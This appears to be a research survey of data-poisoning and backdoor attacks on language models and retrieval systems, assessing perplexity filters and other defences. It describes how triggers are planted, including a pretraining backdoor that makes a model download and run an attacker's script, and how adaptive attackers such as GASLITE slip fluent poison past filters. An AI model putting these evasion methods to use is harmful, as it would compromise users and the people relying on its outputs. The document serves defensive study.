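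Qi and colleagues also tried cleaning the training data, by deleting outlier words from every film review before training the classifier. This worked better than cleaning the inputs afterwards. The success rate of rare-word triggers against BERT fell from 100% to 13%, and the rate for common-word triggers fell from 93% to 17%. Presumably the cleaning only has to remove the trigger from enough examples to stop the model from learning it. A defence that searches the training data for influential keywords and discards the examples containing them lowered the rare-word attack's success rate only to 79%.

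The same cleaning lowered the success rate of trigger sentences only from 100% to 97%. ONION deleted some words from the sentence, and the model learned the remaining words as the trigger.

### Where ONION fails

Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed in *BadPre* that an attacker can get past ONION by inserting two triggers next to each other. They planted a backdoor in BERT, so classifiers built from it inherited the backdoor. One trigger word lowered accuracy on film reviews from 92% to 51%, and ONION, with a strict threshold of 10, restored it to normal. With two adjacent triggers, accuracy stayed low because ONION usually deleted only one and the other still worked.

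The position may matter because one odd string can make another less surprising. In the invented sentence, suppose the first trigger adds 12 nats to the negative log-likelihood, but the second adds only 4 when it comes right after the first.

| Triggers in the sentence | Perplexity | After deleting one trigger | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 113 | 55 | 58 |
| Two, far apart (12 nats each) | 207 | 113 | 94 |
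| Two, side by side (12 and 4 nats) | 106 | 113 | −7 |

When ONION deletes either of two adjacent triggers, the other is left as a single out-of-place word that adds 12 nats to the negative log-likelihood, so the perplexity doesn't fall. Triggers that are far apart should be easier to find than a single trigger.

Qi and colleagues inserted trigger words at random positions. For common words, ONION did better on tweets (three triggers) and news (five) than on film reviews (one). For rare words, it did worse. A single rare word that the filter misses may be enough to activate a backdoor, while common words, which also occur in clean text, may work only in combination. The three datasets also differ in other ways, so the number of triggers may not be the cause.

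Perplexity filtering is also weaker on long text. Deleting the trigger lowers the perplexity by only 1.3 in the 200-token passage, compared with 58 in the ten-word sentence, so a threshold that works for tweets would miss the trigger in the longer passage. This may explain why ONION could not defend against attacks on IMDB's long film reviews in *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023).

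The method is also slow, because GPT-2 has to rescore each passage once for each word in it, with that word deleted. For a million 100-word passages, the earlier estimate of ten minutes with the smallest GPT-2 would become about 17 hours.

ONION can't find a trigger if no word is out of place. An attacker can rewrite the poisoned examples to share a sentence structure, such as an opening clause that begins with "when". *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) reports that ONION does poorly on such triggers because the change in perplexity from deleting a word doesn't reveal them. ONION should also do poorly when the trigger is a writing style, since deleting one word leaves the style intact.

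A defender might also notice these attacks because many training examples share an unusual sentence structure. In *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (Chen, Cheng and Huang, 2023), a sentence-structure attack had to poison more than 20% of the training set, whereas an attack with an inserted sentence reached 95% success with 1%. Defenders can also paraphrase each text by translating it into another language and back. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) reports that this method and a related one, which alters the sentence structure, eliminate many such triggers.

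A trigger can also be an ordinary word that fits its sentence. Chen, Cheng and Huang poisoned English-German translation data by replacing "him" or "her" with the surname Brunson and putting a word of their choice in the translation. They argue that the sentence keeps a low perplexity because a surname fits wherever the pronoun did. With 0.02% of the data poisoned, or about 900 of 4.5 million sentence pairs, the model produced the chosen word in 90.3% of test sentences that contained the name. With 0.2% poisoned, the rate was 96.7%.

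The association between trigger and label can reveal poisoned examples even when their wording doesn't. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, filter out examples containing simple features that correlate unusually strongly with one label. They report a near-perfect defence against inserted triggers.

### Poison that never mentions the trigger

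Searching for the trigger phrase won't find poisoned examples that don't contain it. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) made a sentiment classifier treat "James Bond: No Time to Die" as positive without using the phrase in any poisoned example. They chose the tokens by estimating how training on each example would change the model's behaviour. One poisoned example was "J flows brilliant is great". With 50 such examples in the training set, the classifier labelled 49% of negative test sentences about the film as positive.

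The poisoned examples are often ungrammatical, so Wallace and colleagues checked whether they could be found by their perplexity. They ranked 6,970 training sentences from highest to lowest perplexity under the smallest GPT-2 model, then counted how many of the 50 poisoned ones a reviewer would find by reading from the top. The first 622 sentences, about 9% of the data, contained an average of 18 poisoned examples across three trigger phrases.

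A reviewer reading 622 sentences at random would find four or five poisoned ones, so the ranking helps. But 97% of the 622 top-ranked sentences were clean, and 32 poisoned sentences ranked below them. Used as a filter at this cutoff, the ranking has a true positive rate of 36% and a false positive rate of 8.7%.

This is much worse than GPT-2's near-perfect separation of token-swapped passages from Wikipedia text, although both attacks swap tokens. Wallace and colleagues partly attribute this to clean reviews that are hard to predict, such as one containing the words "#9 never quite ignites". The reviews are also short, which makes their scores noisy, and the poisoned ones often keep readable fragments of the original sentences.

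Wallace and colleagues had more success by comparing the classifier's internal representation of each training sentence with those of misclassified test sentences containing the trigger phrase. This method found 42 of the 50 poisoned examples after checking 1,555 sentences, or 22% of the data. Unlike the perplexity ranking, it requires the defender to know the trigger phrase already.

Wallace and colleagues also poisoned a language model to write negative text about the Apple iPhone. With 150 poisoned examples that never mentioned the product, nearly 20% of the model's continuations were negative. Some of these examples are close to normal English, such as a complaint about the phone models of a "Microsoft iPad". They ran the perplexity ranking only on the sentiment data, and it would probably find fewer of the iPhone examples.

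### Perplexity as a quality filter for web text

Some developers of language models already use perplexity to filter web text for pretraining, though they aim to remove junk rather than poison. *CCNet* (2019) is an early example, and *CCMatrix* (2019), which reuses its data, describes the steps. The CCNet pipeline first removes duplicate paragraphs, which make up as much as 70% of the raw crawl, and identifies each document's language. It then scores the documents with a language model trained on Wikipedia and keeps those with low perplexity.

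Removing duplicates alone could stop a careless attacker who posts the same paragraph hundreds of times. The perplexity step should remove gibberish, whatever its origin. Discarding some clean documents matters less in training data than in a retrieval corpus, where a missing passage may be the only one that answers a question. It can still bias the training data, as the losses on code and scientific papers in *The Pile*'s comparison suggest.

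Perplexity is no longer the obvious choice for filtering training data. *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (2024) describes a small text classifier as the best quality filter of its time, better than all the heavier language-model methods researchers had compared it with. Developers who use such a classifier may not compute perplexity at all.

*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) replaces perplexity with token frequency, which is a token's count in the corpus divided by the total number of tokens. The filter computes the mean and standard deviation of these frequencies within each document and uses them to identify noisy documents. A language model's probability for a token reflects both how common the token is and how well it fits the context, but this filter measures only how common it is. The paper reports that the method is more than 1,000 times faster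 than perplexity filtering and that models trained on the filtered data had the highest average score across 20 benchmarks.

A filter based on token frequencies may be a worse defence against poison, because shuffling a document's words doesn't change those frequencies and the filter therefore cannot distinguish a sensible paragraph from a scrambled one. It should still flag a long string of random tokens, because most tokens in a large vocabulary are rare. Neither prediction comes from a test on poisoned text.

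### Gibberish and ordinary prose in pretraining data

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger. A perplexity filter should catch these documents easily, because each one opens with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. This is an inference from the documents' structure, as Souly and colleagues did not run a filter.

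A rough calculation supports this. The attacker draws the random tokens from a vocabulary of about 200,000, so even a model that knew how they were drawn would average log(200,000), or 12.2 nats, on each. Each document has about 650 random tokens, which contribute about 7,900 nats, and the ordinary opening adds about 400. The documents average 1,680 tokens when counted with the models' own tokeniser, which splits the gibberish more finely. The mean is therefore about 5 nats per token, a perplexity of about 140, compared with Li and colleagues' threshold of 45.6 for web documents. The exact figure depends on the scoring model's tokeniser, but a model that doesn't know how the attacker drew the tokens should give a much higher one.

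Such a filter could miss some documents and still stop the attack. Catching 90% of the 250 would leave 25, and 100 were too few to plant the trigger. The attacker could respond by posting more. If the filter has a true positive rate of t, the attacker would have to post about 250 / (1 − t) documents to get 250 through, which is 2,500 at 90% and 25,000 at 99%.

Souly and colleagues also planted triggers with effects other than gibberish. One made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Another, planted during fine-tuning (later training on a smaller dataset), made a model answer harmful questions that it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the trigger for harmful answers.

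A perplexity filter would probably do worse on this kind of poisoned text. English followed by fluent German may have high perplexity under GPT-2, but so do many clean multilingual pages. A harmful answer can also be fluent, with only the trigger looking unusual.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by researchers at Berkeley, Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere, goes further by hiding an instruction in ordinary-looking documents. The planted behaviour is to download and run a script from the attacker's server. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the poisoned documents as changelogs, forum answers, commit messages and other technical texts. Each document states as fact that the trigger calls for that command. One trigger was a rare string of ten punctuation marks, and the other was any file path containing "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request.

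With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, a 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts containing such a path, compared with 10.5% of prompts containing the rare string. The study also tried poison in the form of example conversations, which are easier to spot because a filter could look for their format. They were much less effective, with rates of 3.2% for the file path and 0% for the rare string.

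The researchers argue that the prose version gives anomaly filters little to detect, but they report no perplexity scores. They added the poison to FineWeb, a web dataset that others had already cleaned, so the poisoned documents never went through that cleaning. Perplexity would probably not separate the poisoned documents from real technical ones, since a language model wrote them and the triggering path looks like any other. Even the rare string may raise a document's perplexity only slightly, because after the first few identical marks the next one is easy to predict.

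This attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents (0.1% of 100 billion tokens), far more text than the gibberish attack. The researchers tried smaller amounts only with the rare string, so nobody knows how few documents the file-path trigger needs. Half a million documents that recommend the same download address might also be easy to find by searching for repeated commands, even if each one reads normally.

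### Poison that works only in a mixture

So far, we have assumed that some documents are harmful and the rest are not. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poisoned examples that had little or no effect alone but planted a backdoor when mixed with clean examples in the training set.

In their main experiment, they told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, each in reply to a request from a user called Michael. The lists contain no German. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added to the training data 100,000 lists written without the German instruction, for users who gave other names or none, the trained model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

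The extra training does not explain this. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and using 20 times as many lists produced at most 4%. In a training set of fixed size, the effect was strongest when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and it disappeared when all or none were.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean examples show the model which feature matters. Every poisoned example combines the number task with the name Michael, so the data cannot reveal which of the two goes with German. The model attributes German mostly to the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists rule this out, because they contain the same task without German, and only the name is left. A simple regression model gives the share of the behaviour that appears when a prompt mentions the trigger:

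L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned task, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is to train the model to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With 5,000 poisoned examples and the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples (q = 1) raises L to 76%, while adding the same number of unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 3%.

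The effect also appears with text that people wrote. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on 600 poisoned examples, each of which answered a request from Michael with just an obsolete bird name from an 1838 book. The model adopted a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its replies to Michael. After they added 20,000 examples with current bird names, the figure rose to 71.9%.

A perplexity filter scores each document separately, so a document gets the same score whether or not the rest of the corpus makes it harmful. Clarke and colleagues did not test perplexity, but it would probably do a poor job of separating poisoned examples from clean ones in the number experiment, because both are lists of arbitrary-looking numbers. Training a model on a suspicious batch to see what it learns can also fail, because the batch may be harmless until someone mixes it with other data.

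Filtering can still help if it can identify the poison, since the model needed about 500 poisoned lists alongside 100,000 clean ones to learn the behaviour. The experiments were limited to language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned instead of training from scratch. Souly and colleagues' gibberish trigger worked about equally well with very different amounts of clean data, so the amount of clean data doesn't always affect how well a trigger works.

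Removing the names from every example eliminated the German answers. Clarke and colleagues therefore suggest removing or standardising features that mark the data's source, such as templates and tags, before mixing datasets, but they have not tested this.

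## Testing on fluent, grammatical poison

Perplexity filters usually do badly against poison that a language model wrote. In some tests the poisoned passages have lower perplexity than the clean ones, so a filter would remove most of the clean passages before it reached the poisoned ones. Part of the problem is specific to perplexity, and part would affect any filter that judges a passage by its text alone.

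### An early case

For each target question, the attacker in *PoisonedRAG* picks a false answer and has a language model write a short passage that supports it. The attacker then puts the question at the front, which makes the passage similar enough to the question for the retriever to return it. The whole passage is ordinary English, whereas earlier attacks used optimised gibberish to get their passages retrieved.

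Kumar and Sahaym's GPT-2 filter had an AUC of 0.773 on these passages but caught none of them at a threshold meant to flag 1% of clean text. The poisoned passages scored higher than most clean ones but lower than the highest-scoring clean ones, and a threshold with a low false positive rate has to be set among those top scores.

### One attack on three corpora

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* presents DEJA, an attack that makes a question-answering system give vague answers instead of false ones. When asked where the film *The Great Outdoors* takes place, the system normally answers Bass Lake, California. After the attack, it names three possible lakes and advises the user to consult several sources. The planted passage claimed that archival records conflict and cited an invented body, the Historical Documentation Standards Initiative.

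The attacker plants one passage per question. It opens with the question, continues with prose on the same topic and ends with the claim that the evidence is unclear. A language model rewrites this last part over several rounds, and the attacker keeps the versions that bring the system's answers closest to the intended vagueness. The attacker never measures perplexity, and the passages are fluent only because a language model writes them.

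The perplexity test used Llama-2-7B as the scoring model and compared the planted passages with clean passages that the retriever had returned. These are the results after the removal of duplicates, with standard deviations in brackets where the paper gives them:

| Dataset | Clean passages | Mean perplexity, clean | Poisoned passages | Mean perplexity, poisoned | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 495 | 29.0 (101.1) | 275 | 12.2 (2.1) | 0.548 |
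| HotpotQA | 477 | 13.3 | 236 | 13.1 | 0.760 |
| FiQA | 488 | 20.1 (13.9) | 275 | 11.4 (1.9) | 0.197 |

With samples of this size, the AUC for Natural Questions has a margin of error of about 0.04, so it is hardly distinguishable from chance. On FiQA the ranking is reversed, with the clean passage having higher perplexity than the poisoned one in about 80% of pairs. Even a threshold at the average clean perplexity of 20.1 would be more than four standard deviations above the poison's mean, so it would flag many clean passages and almost no poison.

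The poison has nearly the same mean perplexity on all three datasets, so the differences in AUC must come mostly from the clean text. HotpotQA's passages are short extracts from Wikipedia, whose standard phrasing is easy to predict, and Llama-2-7B may have seen many of them in training. FiQA's passages are financial advice written in people's own words. A filter's result on one corpus therefore poorly predicts its result on another, even against the same attack.

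### Why the average perplexity misleads

On HotpotQA, a poisoned passage has higher perplexity than a clean one in 76% of pairs (AUC 0.760), even though the two groups' means differ by only 0.2. A few clean passages with high perplexity can produce this combination by raising the clean mean. For example, if eight of ten clean passages have a perplexity of 10 and the other two have 26.5, their mean is 13.3, but a poisoned passage at 13.1 still scores higher than eight of the ten.

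The means for Natural Questions are misleading in the opposite direction. The AUC is slightly above 0.5, although a clean mean more than twice the poisoned mean suggests a strongly reversed ranking. The likely cause is again a handful of outliers. A single clean passage with a perplexity of about 2,250 would be enough to give the 495 clean passages a standard deviation of 101. Since the poisoned passages' perplexities cluster tightly around 12, an AUC near 0.5 implies that the median for clean passages is also near 12.

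An AUC of 0.760 still doesn't make the filter usable on HotpotQA. If the poisoned passages there score as close together as they do on the other two datasets, about 24% of clean passages score higher than nearly all of them. A threshold would then catch almost no poison until it was low enough to flag those clean passages, and a slightly lower one would catch almost all of it. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* likewise concludes that any threshold low enough to catch the attack would flag too many legitimate documents.

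### False evidence and rewritten documents

Wu and colleagues report another reversed result. Their attack, ADMIT, plants passages of up to 50 words that make an automated fact-checker reverse its verdict on a claim. They took 100 claims from each of four datasets and mixed one poisoned passage per claim with the nine most relevant clean ones. The AUC was 0.23. At a setting that caught fewer than 20% of the poisoned passages, the filter flagged more than 60% of the clean ones, which is worse than flagging passages at random.

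This result points in the same direction as the one on FiQA, but the figure is weak evidence. Wu and colleagues name a tokeniser but no scoring model, and they don't say which of the four datasets their single AUC comes from.

ADMIT's method helps to explain why its passages look normal. The attacker's model reads genuine evidence about the claim, writes a passage, and tries again if a stand-in fact-checker rejects it. In one example, the passage had to support the claim that Amsterdam is not the capital of the Netherlands. The checker rejected a first attempt, which stated that official registries list no capital. The successful version described Amsterdam as the constitutional capital and The Hague, where the government sits, as the capital in practice. The checker is also a language model, so searching for passages it accepts will tend to favour wording to which language models assign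 high probability.

MIRAGE uses a language model to rewrite a genuine document with some of the facts changed. The model is instructed to preserve the original's tone, style and structure, and then works likely user questions into the prose. On a biomedical corpus, Chen and colleagues found that the planted document reached the top five results for 75.7% of questions. When it did, 78.3% of the answers repeated the false claim.

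The main experiments used 1,000 planted documents per corpus. Under Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the MIRAGE documents had about the same median log-perplexity as benign ones, and Chen and colleagues describe the two distributions as statistically indistinguishable. Equal medians alone would be weaker evidence, because they are compatible with any AUC from 0.25 to 0.75.

A more capable model did no better. Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4o mini, a chatbot model from OpenAI, to classify documents as benign or poisoned. It caught all of the gibberish made by gradient-based methods, but only 2.6% of the MIRAGE documents and 1.1% of passages made with *PoisonedRAG*'s method. It flagged no benign documents in any of these tests. The size and age of GPT-2 and other scoring models therefore don't fully explain why they miss fluent poison.

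### Web pages rewritten to win citations

The web pages in Li and colleagues' study are an extreme case because they don't need to contain any false statements. Publishers want AI search engines to cite their pages, and several automated methods rewrite pages to encourage this, for example by adding statistics and citations and making the tone more authoritative. Li and colleagues treat the rewriting as an attack when someone uses it to manipulate the engine's answers.

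The test paired each of 88 search queries with seven methods of rewriting a page, for a total of 616 cases. In each case the search engine had ten candidate pages, one rewritten and nine untouched. The GPT-2 filter moved any page with a perplexity above 45.6 to the bottom of the list, and a language model then wrote an answer from the top five.

The filter flagged so few rewritten pages that it had almost no effect on the attack. The rewritten page was among the top five in 345 of the 616 cases without the filter and in 341 with it. The filter removed eight rewritten pages from the top five, but four others moved up into it when the filter demoted clean pages above them.

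| Model that writes the answer | Answers citing the rewritten page, no defence | With the perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.9% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49.4% | 48.9% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 52.8% | 52.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 51.1% | 52.1% |
| Average | 50.3% | 50.0% |

Li and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 rate how much the rewritten page had influenced each answer, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 36.0 without the filter and 36.6 with it. This test is a good indication of what a defender could expect in practice because, unlike many tests on fluent poison, it calibrated the threshold on clean text alone and measured the effect on the finished answers.

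### Why fluent poison looks clean

Perplexity filters can miss fluent poison partly because false statements can be as predictable as true ones. Even when the scoring model assigns the right answer a higher probability, the error may affect only one or two tokens. Suppose a 150-token passage has a perplexity of 15 with the correct name, which the model gives a probability of 0.3. Substituting a false name with a probability of 0.01 adds 3.4 nats to the passage's total loss and raises its perplexity to 15.3. Later mentions of the false name add almost nothing to the loss.

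The second reason is that text from a language model tends to be more predictable than text from a person. Suppose a scoring model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three candidates for the next word. A writer who always picks the most likely word produces text with a perplexity of 2. Using the three words in proportion to their probabilities gives a perplexity of 2.8, and favouring the rarer words raises it further. Many text generators lean towards the most likely words, and training a model to be a helpful assistant narrows its style further.

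More generally, the average surprise per token has two parts:

average negative log-likelihood = entropy of the writer + divergence of the scoring model from the writer

The entropy measures how unpredictable the text would be even to a reader who knew all the writer's habits. The divergence measures the extra unpredictability when the scoring model's predictions differ from those habits. Poison written by a language model is likely to be low on both, because the model has a narrower range of phrasing than a crowd of human authors and was trained on much the same kind of text as the scoring model. With invented figures, model-written text with an entropy of 2.2 nats and a divergence of 0.3 has a perplexity of exp(2.5), or about 12. Human text with an entropy of 2.4 and a divergence of 0.6 has a perplexity of exp(3.0), or about 20. These perplexities are close to the poisoned and clean means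 on FiQA.

Many detectors of machine-written text rely on the same difference and treat unusually low perplexity as a sign that a model wrote the text. A poison filter that flags high perplexity instead treats low perplexity as a sign that the text is clean. If both used the same scoring model, the filter would rate the detector's most suspect passages as the cleanest.

The difference in perplexity between human and machine writing varies by dataset. HotpotQA's passages come from Wikipedia, where opening sentences follow a few standard patterns, and a scoring model trained on the articles will assign them even lower perplexity. On this dataset, poison written by a language model can have higher perplexity than most of the clean text.

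Repetition probably lowers the scores too, because DEJA's passages begin with the user's question and then reuse its vocabulary, and *PoisonedRAG*'s passages also begin with the question. None of these tests measured how much the repetition lowers the scores.

Perplexity varies far more among clean passages than among poisoned ones. Its standard deviation was about 48 times as large for clean text on Natural Questions and about seven times as large on FiQA. A retrieval corpus contains the work of thousands of authors, along with tables, lists and damaged formatting, while the poison in one experiment comes from one procedure and usually one model. A threshold high enough to spare the oddest clean passages is therefore far above the perplexity of the poison, which all resembles competent, average prose.

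### A limit on every text filter

A simple argument limits how well any filter can separate two kinds of text. Let P(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen clean passage has the exact text x, and let Q(x) be the same for a poisoned passage. A filter flags some set of texts, A. Its true positive rate is the sum of Q(x) over that set, and its false positive rate is the sum of P(x) over the same set. Therefore

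true positive rate − false positive rate = sum over x in A of [Q(x) − P(x)]

This sum is largest if A contains every text for which Q(x) is greater than P(x), and no others. Adding any other text would add zero or a negative number. The largest possible value is called the total variation distance between the two distributions:

TV = ½ × sum over all x of |Q(x) − P(x)|

The probabilities in each distribution add up to 1, so the total amount by which Q exceeds P equals the total amount by which P exceeds Q. The sum of absolute differences counts both, and the factor of one half corrects for this. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

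If a filter sees only the text, its detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the clean and poisoned text distributions, however good its scoring model is. If TV is 0.1, a filter with a 1% false positive rate can catch at most 11% of the poison. If TV is 0, the filter flags poisoned and clean text at the same rate.

A filter that uses only the perplexity faces the same limit with the distributions of perplexity in place of those of the full text. That limit can only be lower, because two passages with the same perplexity look identical to the filter even if one of them is obviously false. Here is an invented example with a reversed ranking:

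| Perplexity | Clean passages | Poisoned passages | Poisoned minus clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 9 to 12 | 15% | 55% | +40 points |
| 12 to 15 | 20% | 30% | +10 points |
| Above 15 | 55% | 5% | −50 points |

The positive differences sum to 50 points, so TV is 0.5. A filter that flagged passages between 9 and 15 would reach this limit, with a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 35%. A normal threshold, which flags everything above some value, does no better than chance at any of the three boundaries. At 15 it flags 55% of the clean passages and 5% of the poison. The AUC is about 0.24, close to the AUC for ADMIT.

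A reversed AUC therefore doesn't mean that perplexity carries no information. The limit on the gap also implies a limit on the AUC, because the true positive rate can never exceed the false positive rate plus TV, or 100%. The area under that boundary is

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

On FiQA, the poison tends to be more predictable than clean text, the opposite of what the filter assumes. Reversing the scores would turn the AUC of 0.197 into 0.803, which is possible only if TV is at least about 0.37. Flagging unusually predictable passages instead would exploit this difference, but *Beyond Explicit Refusals* warns that it would also penalise some of the most reliable clean passages.

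Even a large TV is of little use if the filter must have a very low false positive rate. Suppose that no text is more than r times as likely among poisoned passages as among clean ones. Adding up over the flagged set gives a second limit:

true positive rate ≤ r × false positive rate

The highest ratio in the table is 55/15, or about 3.7. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best filter based on these bands would catch only 3.7% of the poison, far less than the 51% that the first limit allows. At the 0.0004% that a corpus the size of Natural Questions requires, it would almost certainly catch none of ten poisoned passages. This limit barely constrains the detection of gibberish, which has an enormous ratio because clean authors practically never produce it.

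Both limits apply to a filter that judges one passage at a time. Judging several passages from the same account together can reveal an attacker. In the example, the chance that ten poisoned passages all have a perplexity between 9 and 15 is about 20%, while for ten independent clean passages it is about 0.003%. But an honest author's posts also resemble one another, so the real difference would be smaller.

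The hardest case is an attacker who writes exactly as honest people do. Li and colleagues point out that legitimate optimisation of a web page and manipulation use the same mechanism but differ in intent. If an honest publisher and an attacker put similar pages through the same rewriting tool, the two sets of pages have the same distribution, so no filter can separate them by their text, though it might use other information such as who published the page. As more honest authors use language models, clean text should also become statistically closer to model-written poison.

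### The best test needs a model of the poison

The filter that catches the most poison at a given false positive rate is known from a basic result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. It ranks passages by the ratio Q(x)/P(x) and flags those with the highest ratios. On a log scale the score is

log Q(x) − log P(x)

A perplexity filter estimates only the second term. It uses the scoring model to approximate the distribution of clean text and flags passages that have low probability under that model. This would be the best possible test if Q(x) were the same for every passage of a given length, because the ratio would then depend only on P(x). Random tokens come close to this, since all strings of the same length are about equally likely. Token-swapped passages are less uniform, but their probability under a model of clean text is so low that ignoring Q makes little difference.

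With fluent poison, Q(x) is high for much the same texts as P(x), so leaving it out can change the verdict. Take two invented passages of 100 tokens, scored with a model of clean text and a model of poisoned text:

| | Fluent passage | Parts list |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-likelihood, clean model | −2.5 | −4.0 |
| Mean log-likelihood, poison model | −2.3 | −5.0 |
| Perplexity under the clean model | 12 | 55 |
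| Log of the ratio for the whole passage | +20 | −100 |

A perplexity filter would flag the parts list, because it is hard to predict, and pass the fluent text. A likelihood ratio, which compares how likely an attacker and an honest author would be to write each passage, would give the opposite result in both cases. It would pass the parts list because an attacker would be even less likely to write it than an honest author.

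The defender usually cannot compute this ratio because the attacker determines Q by choosing the language model, the instructions and the subject, and can change them after the defender has built the test. A defender could use another language model as a rough substitute for Q, but this would mainly identify machine-written text, including honest text that people wrote with a chatbot's help.

The usual way to learn about Q is to collect examples. A classifier trained on poisoned and clean passages in effect estimates the ratio, so it can be very accurate on familiar attacks. It can fail on a new attack because that attack has a different Q.

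The rewritten pages had detectable features in common, even across different rewriting methods. Li and colleagues trained a model to rank original pages above their rewritten versions, using only 36 examples from three of the seven methods. They then tested it on all seven, with GPT-5.5 writing the answers. The share of answers that cited the rewritten page fell from 45.5% to 10.1%, whereas the perplexity filter lowered it only to 43.7%. GPT-2 perplexity didn't pick up the shared features because rewriting a page in a more authoritative style need not make its words any harder to predict.

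## Testing against an attacker who knows about the filter

The near-perfect results on token-swapped passages came from tests against attackers who didn't try to make their text look natural. An adaptive attacker knows that the filter exists and shapes the text to pass it. In published tests against perplexity filters, adaptive attackers kept at least about half of their success, and often most of it.

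### Why the test needs an adaptive attacker

Anyone can download GPT-2, so an attacker can score each draft in advance and post only those that pass the filter. Unlike someone who poisons training data, an attacker who targets a retrieval corpus often arrives when the filter is already running. The attacker can then estimate the threshold by posting harmless passages and watching which ones disappear.

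A test that uses only an ordinary attack measures protection against people who don't know about the filter. A more useful test reports three success rates at a stated false positive rate: the ordinary attack without the filter, the ordinary attack with it, and the best attack the tester can build using text that scores as natural. Suppose these are 80%, 2% and 65%. The filter lowers the success rate by 78 percentage points for an attacker who ignores it, but by only 15 for one who plans for it.

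The third figure is a minimum, since a more skilled attacker might do better. An adaptive test can therefore show that a filter fails, but not that it will stop a stronger attack.

### GASLITE with and without natural text

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, ran a test against an attacker who knows about the filter. Their attack, GASLITE, pushes a message to people who search for a particular subject, such as Harry Potter or mortgages. Each passage opens with the message in plain English and continues with 100 optimised tokens. They added ten passages per subject to the 8.8 million in MS MARCO. With the E5 retriever, at least one of the ten reached the top ten results for 70% of queries, averaged over eight subjects. The attacker had seen other queries on the same subjects, but not the ones used in the test.

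Ben-Tov and Sharif set the perplexity threshold at the highest value among benign passages, so the filter flagged none of them. Even this lenient filter was effective against the ordinary attack, because most of each adversarial passage was gibberish.

Ben-Tov and Sharif then tried three versions of the attack designed to pass the filter. One kept the passages near the average perplexity of clean text, another used only tokens that GPT-2 considered likely, and the third cut the optimised part from 100 tokens to ten. They report that all three kept most of the attack's success after filtering, although elsewhere they put the figure for the first version at roughly half. Half of the attack's 70% success rate would still be about 35% of queries, from ten passages among 8.8 million. They also report that these versions did better after filtering than earlier attacks did without a filter.

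The first version of the attack probably sacrificed more than necessary. The filter's threshold was the maximum perplexity of clean text, so an attacker who only wanted to pass could have stopped at a perplexity well above the clean average.

The ten-token version works because the message's more predictable tokens lower the passage's average negative log-likelihood. Suppose the message has 25 tokens that average 3.5 nats, and the optimised tokens average 9. The passage has a perplexity of about 2,700 with 100 optimised tokens but about 160 with ten, and some short clean passages score higher than that.

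Ben-Tov and Sharif tested the perplexity filter on only one retriever, E5. Without a filter, the same attack succeeded on 27% to 100% of queries across nine retrievers, so the drop in success from using natural wording may also vary by retriever.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested a cap on the size of passage embeddings, a defence that Zhong and colleagues had proposed alongside the GPT-2 score. On a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO, GASLITE succeeded on 99.9% of queries without a defence and on 9.6% when it had to keep its embeddings small enough to pass. Ben-Tov and Sharif expect that a better attack could raise the second figure, and the cap is useful only for retrievers whose scores depend on embedding size. The cap still reduced the attack's success by about nine-tenths, compared with half at most for the perplexity filter.

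### Low perplexity is not the same as readability

Text can have low perplexity and still make no sense, like the nonsense documents from Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues. In *Adversarial Decoding*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2024) tested whether a defender could detect such text by asking a language model whether it is readable.

They compared two filters. One measured perplexity with a chat version of Llama-2-7B, and the other asked GPT-4o to rate each text's readability from 0 to 5. The poison came from two attacks that both aim for low perplexity. BEAST, an earlier method, does nothing more to make its text readable. Adversarial Decoding, which Zhang and colleagues devised, also favours wording that a language model judges to be readable. They set each filter to catch 80% of the poison and measured how many genuine MS MARCO passages it flagged as well:

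| Attack | Clean passages flagged, perplexity | Clean passages flagged, readability judge |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial Decoding | 16.7% | 63.3% |

The perplexity filter was of little use against either attack. Flagging 13.3% of MS MARCO would remove about 1.2 million clean passages. The readability judge caught BEAST's text without flagging any clean passages, so the text was easy to recognise as nonsense despite its low perplexity.

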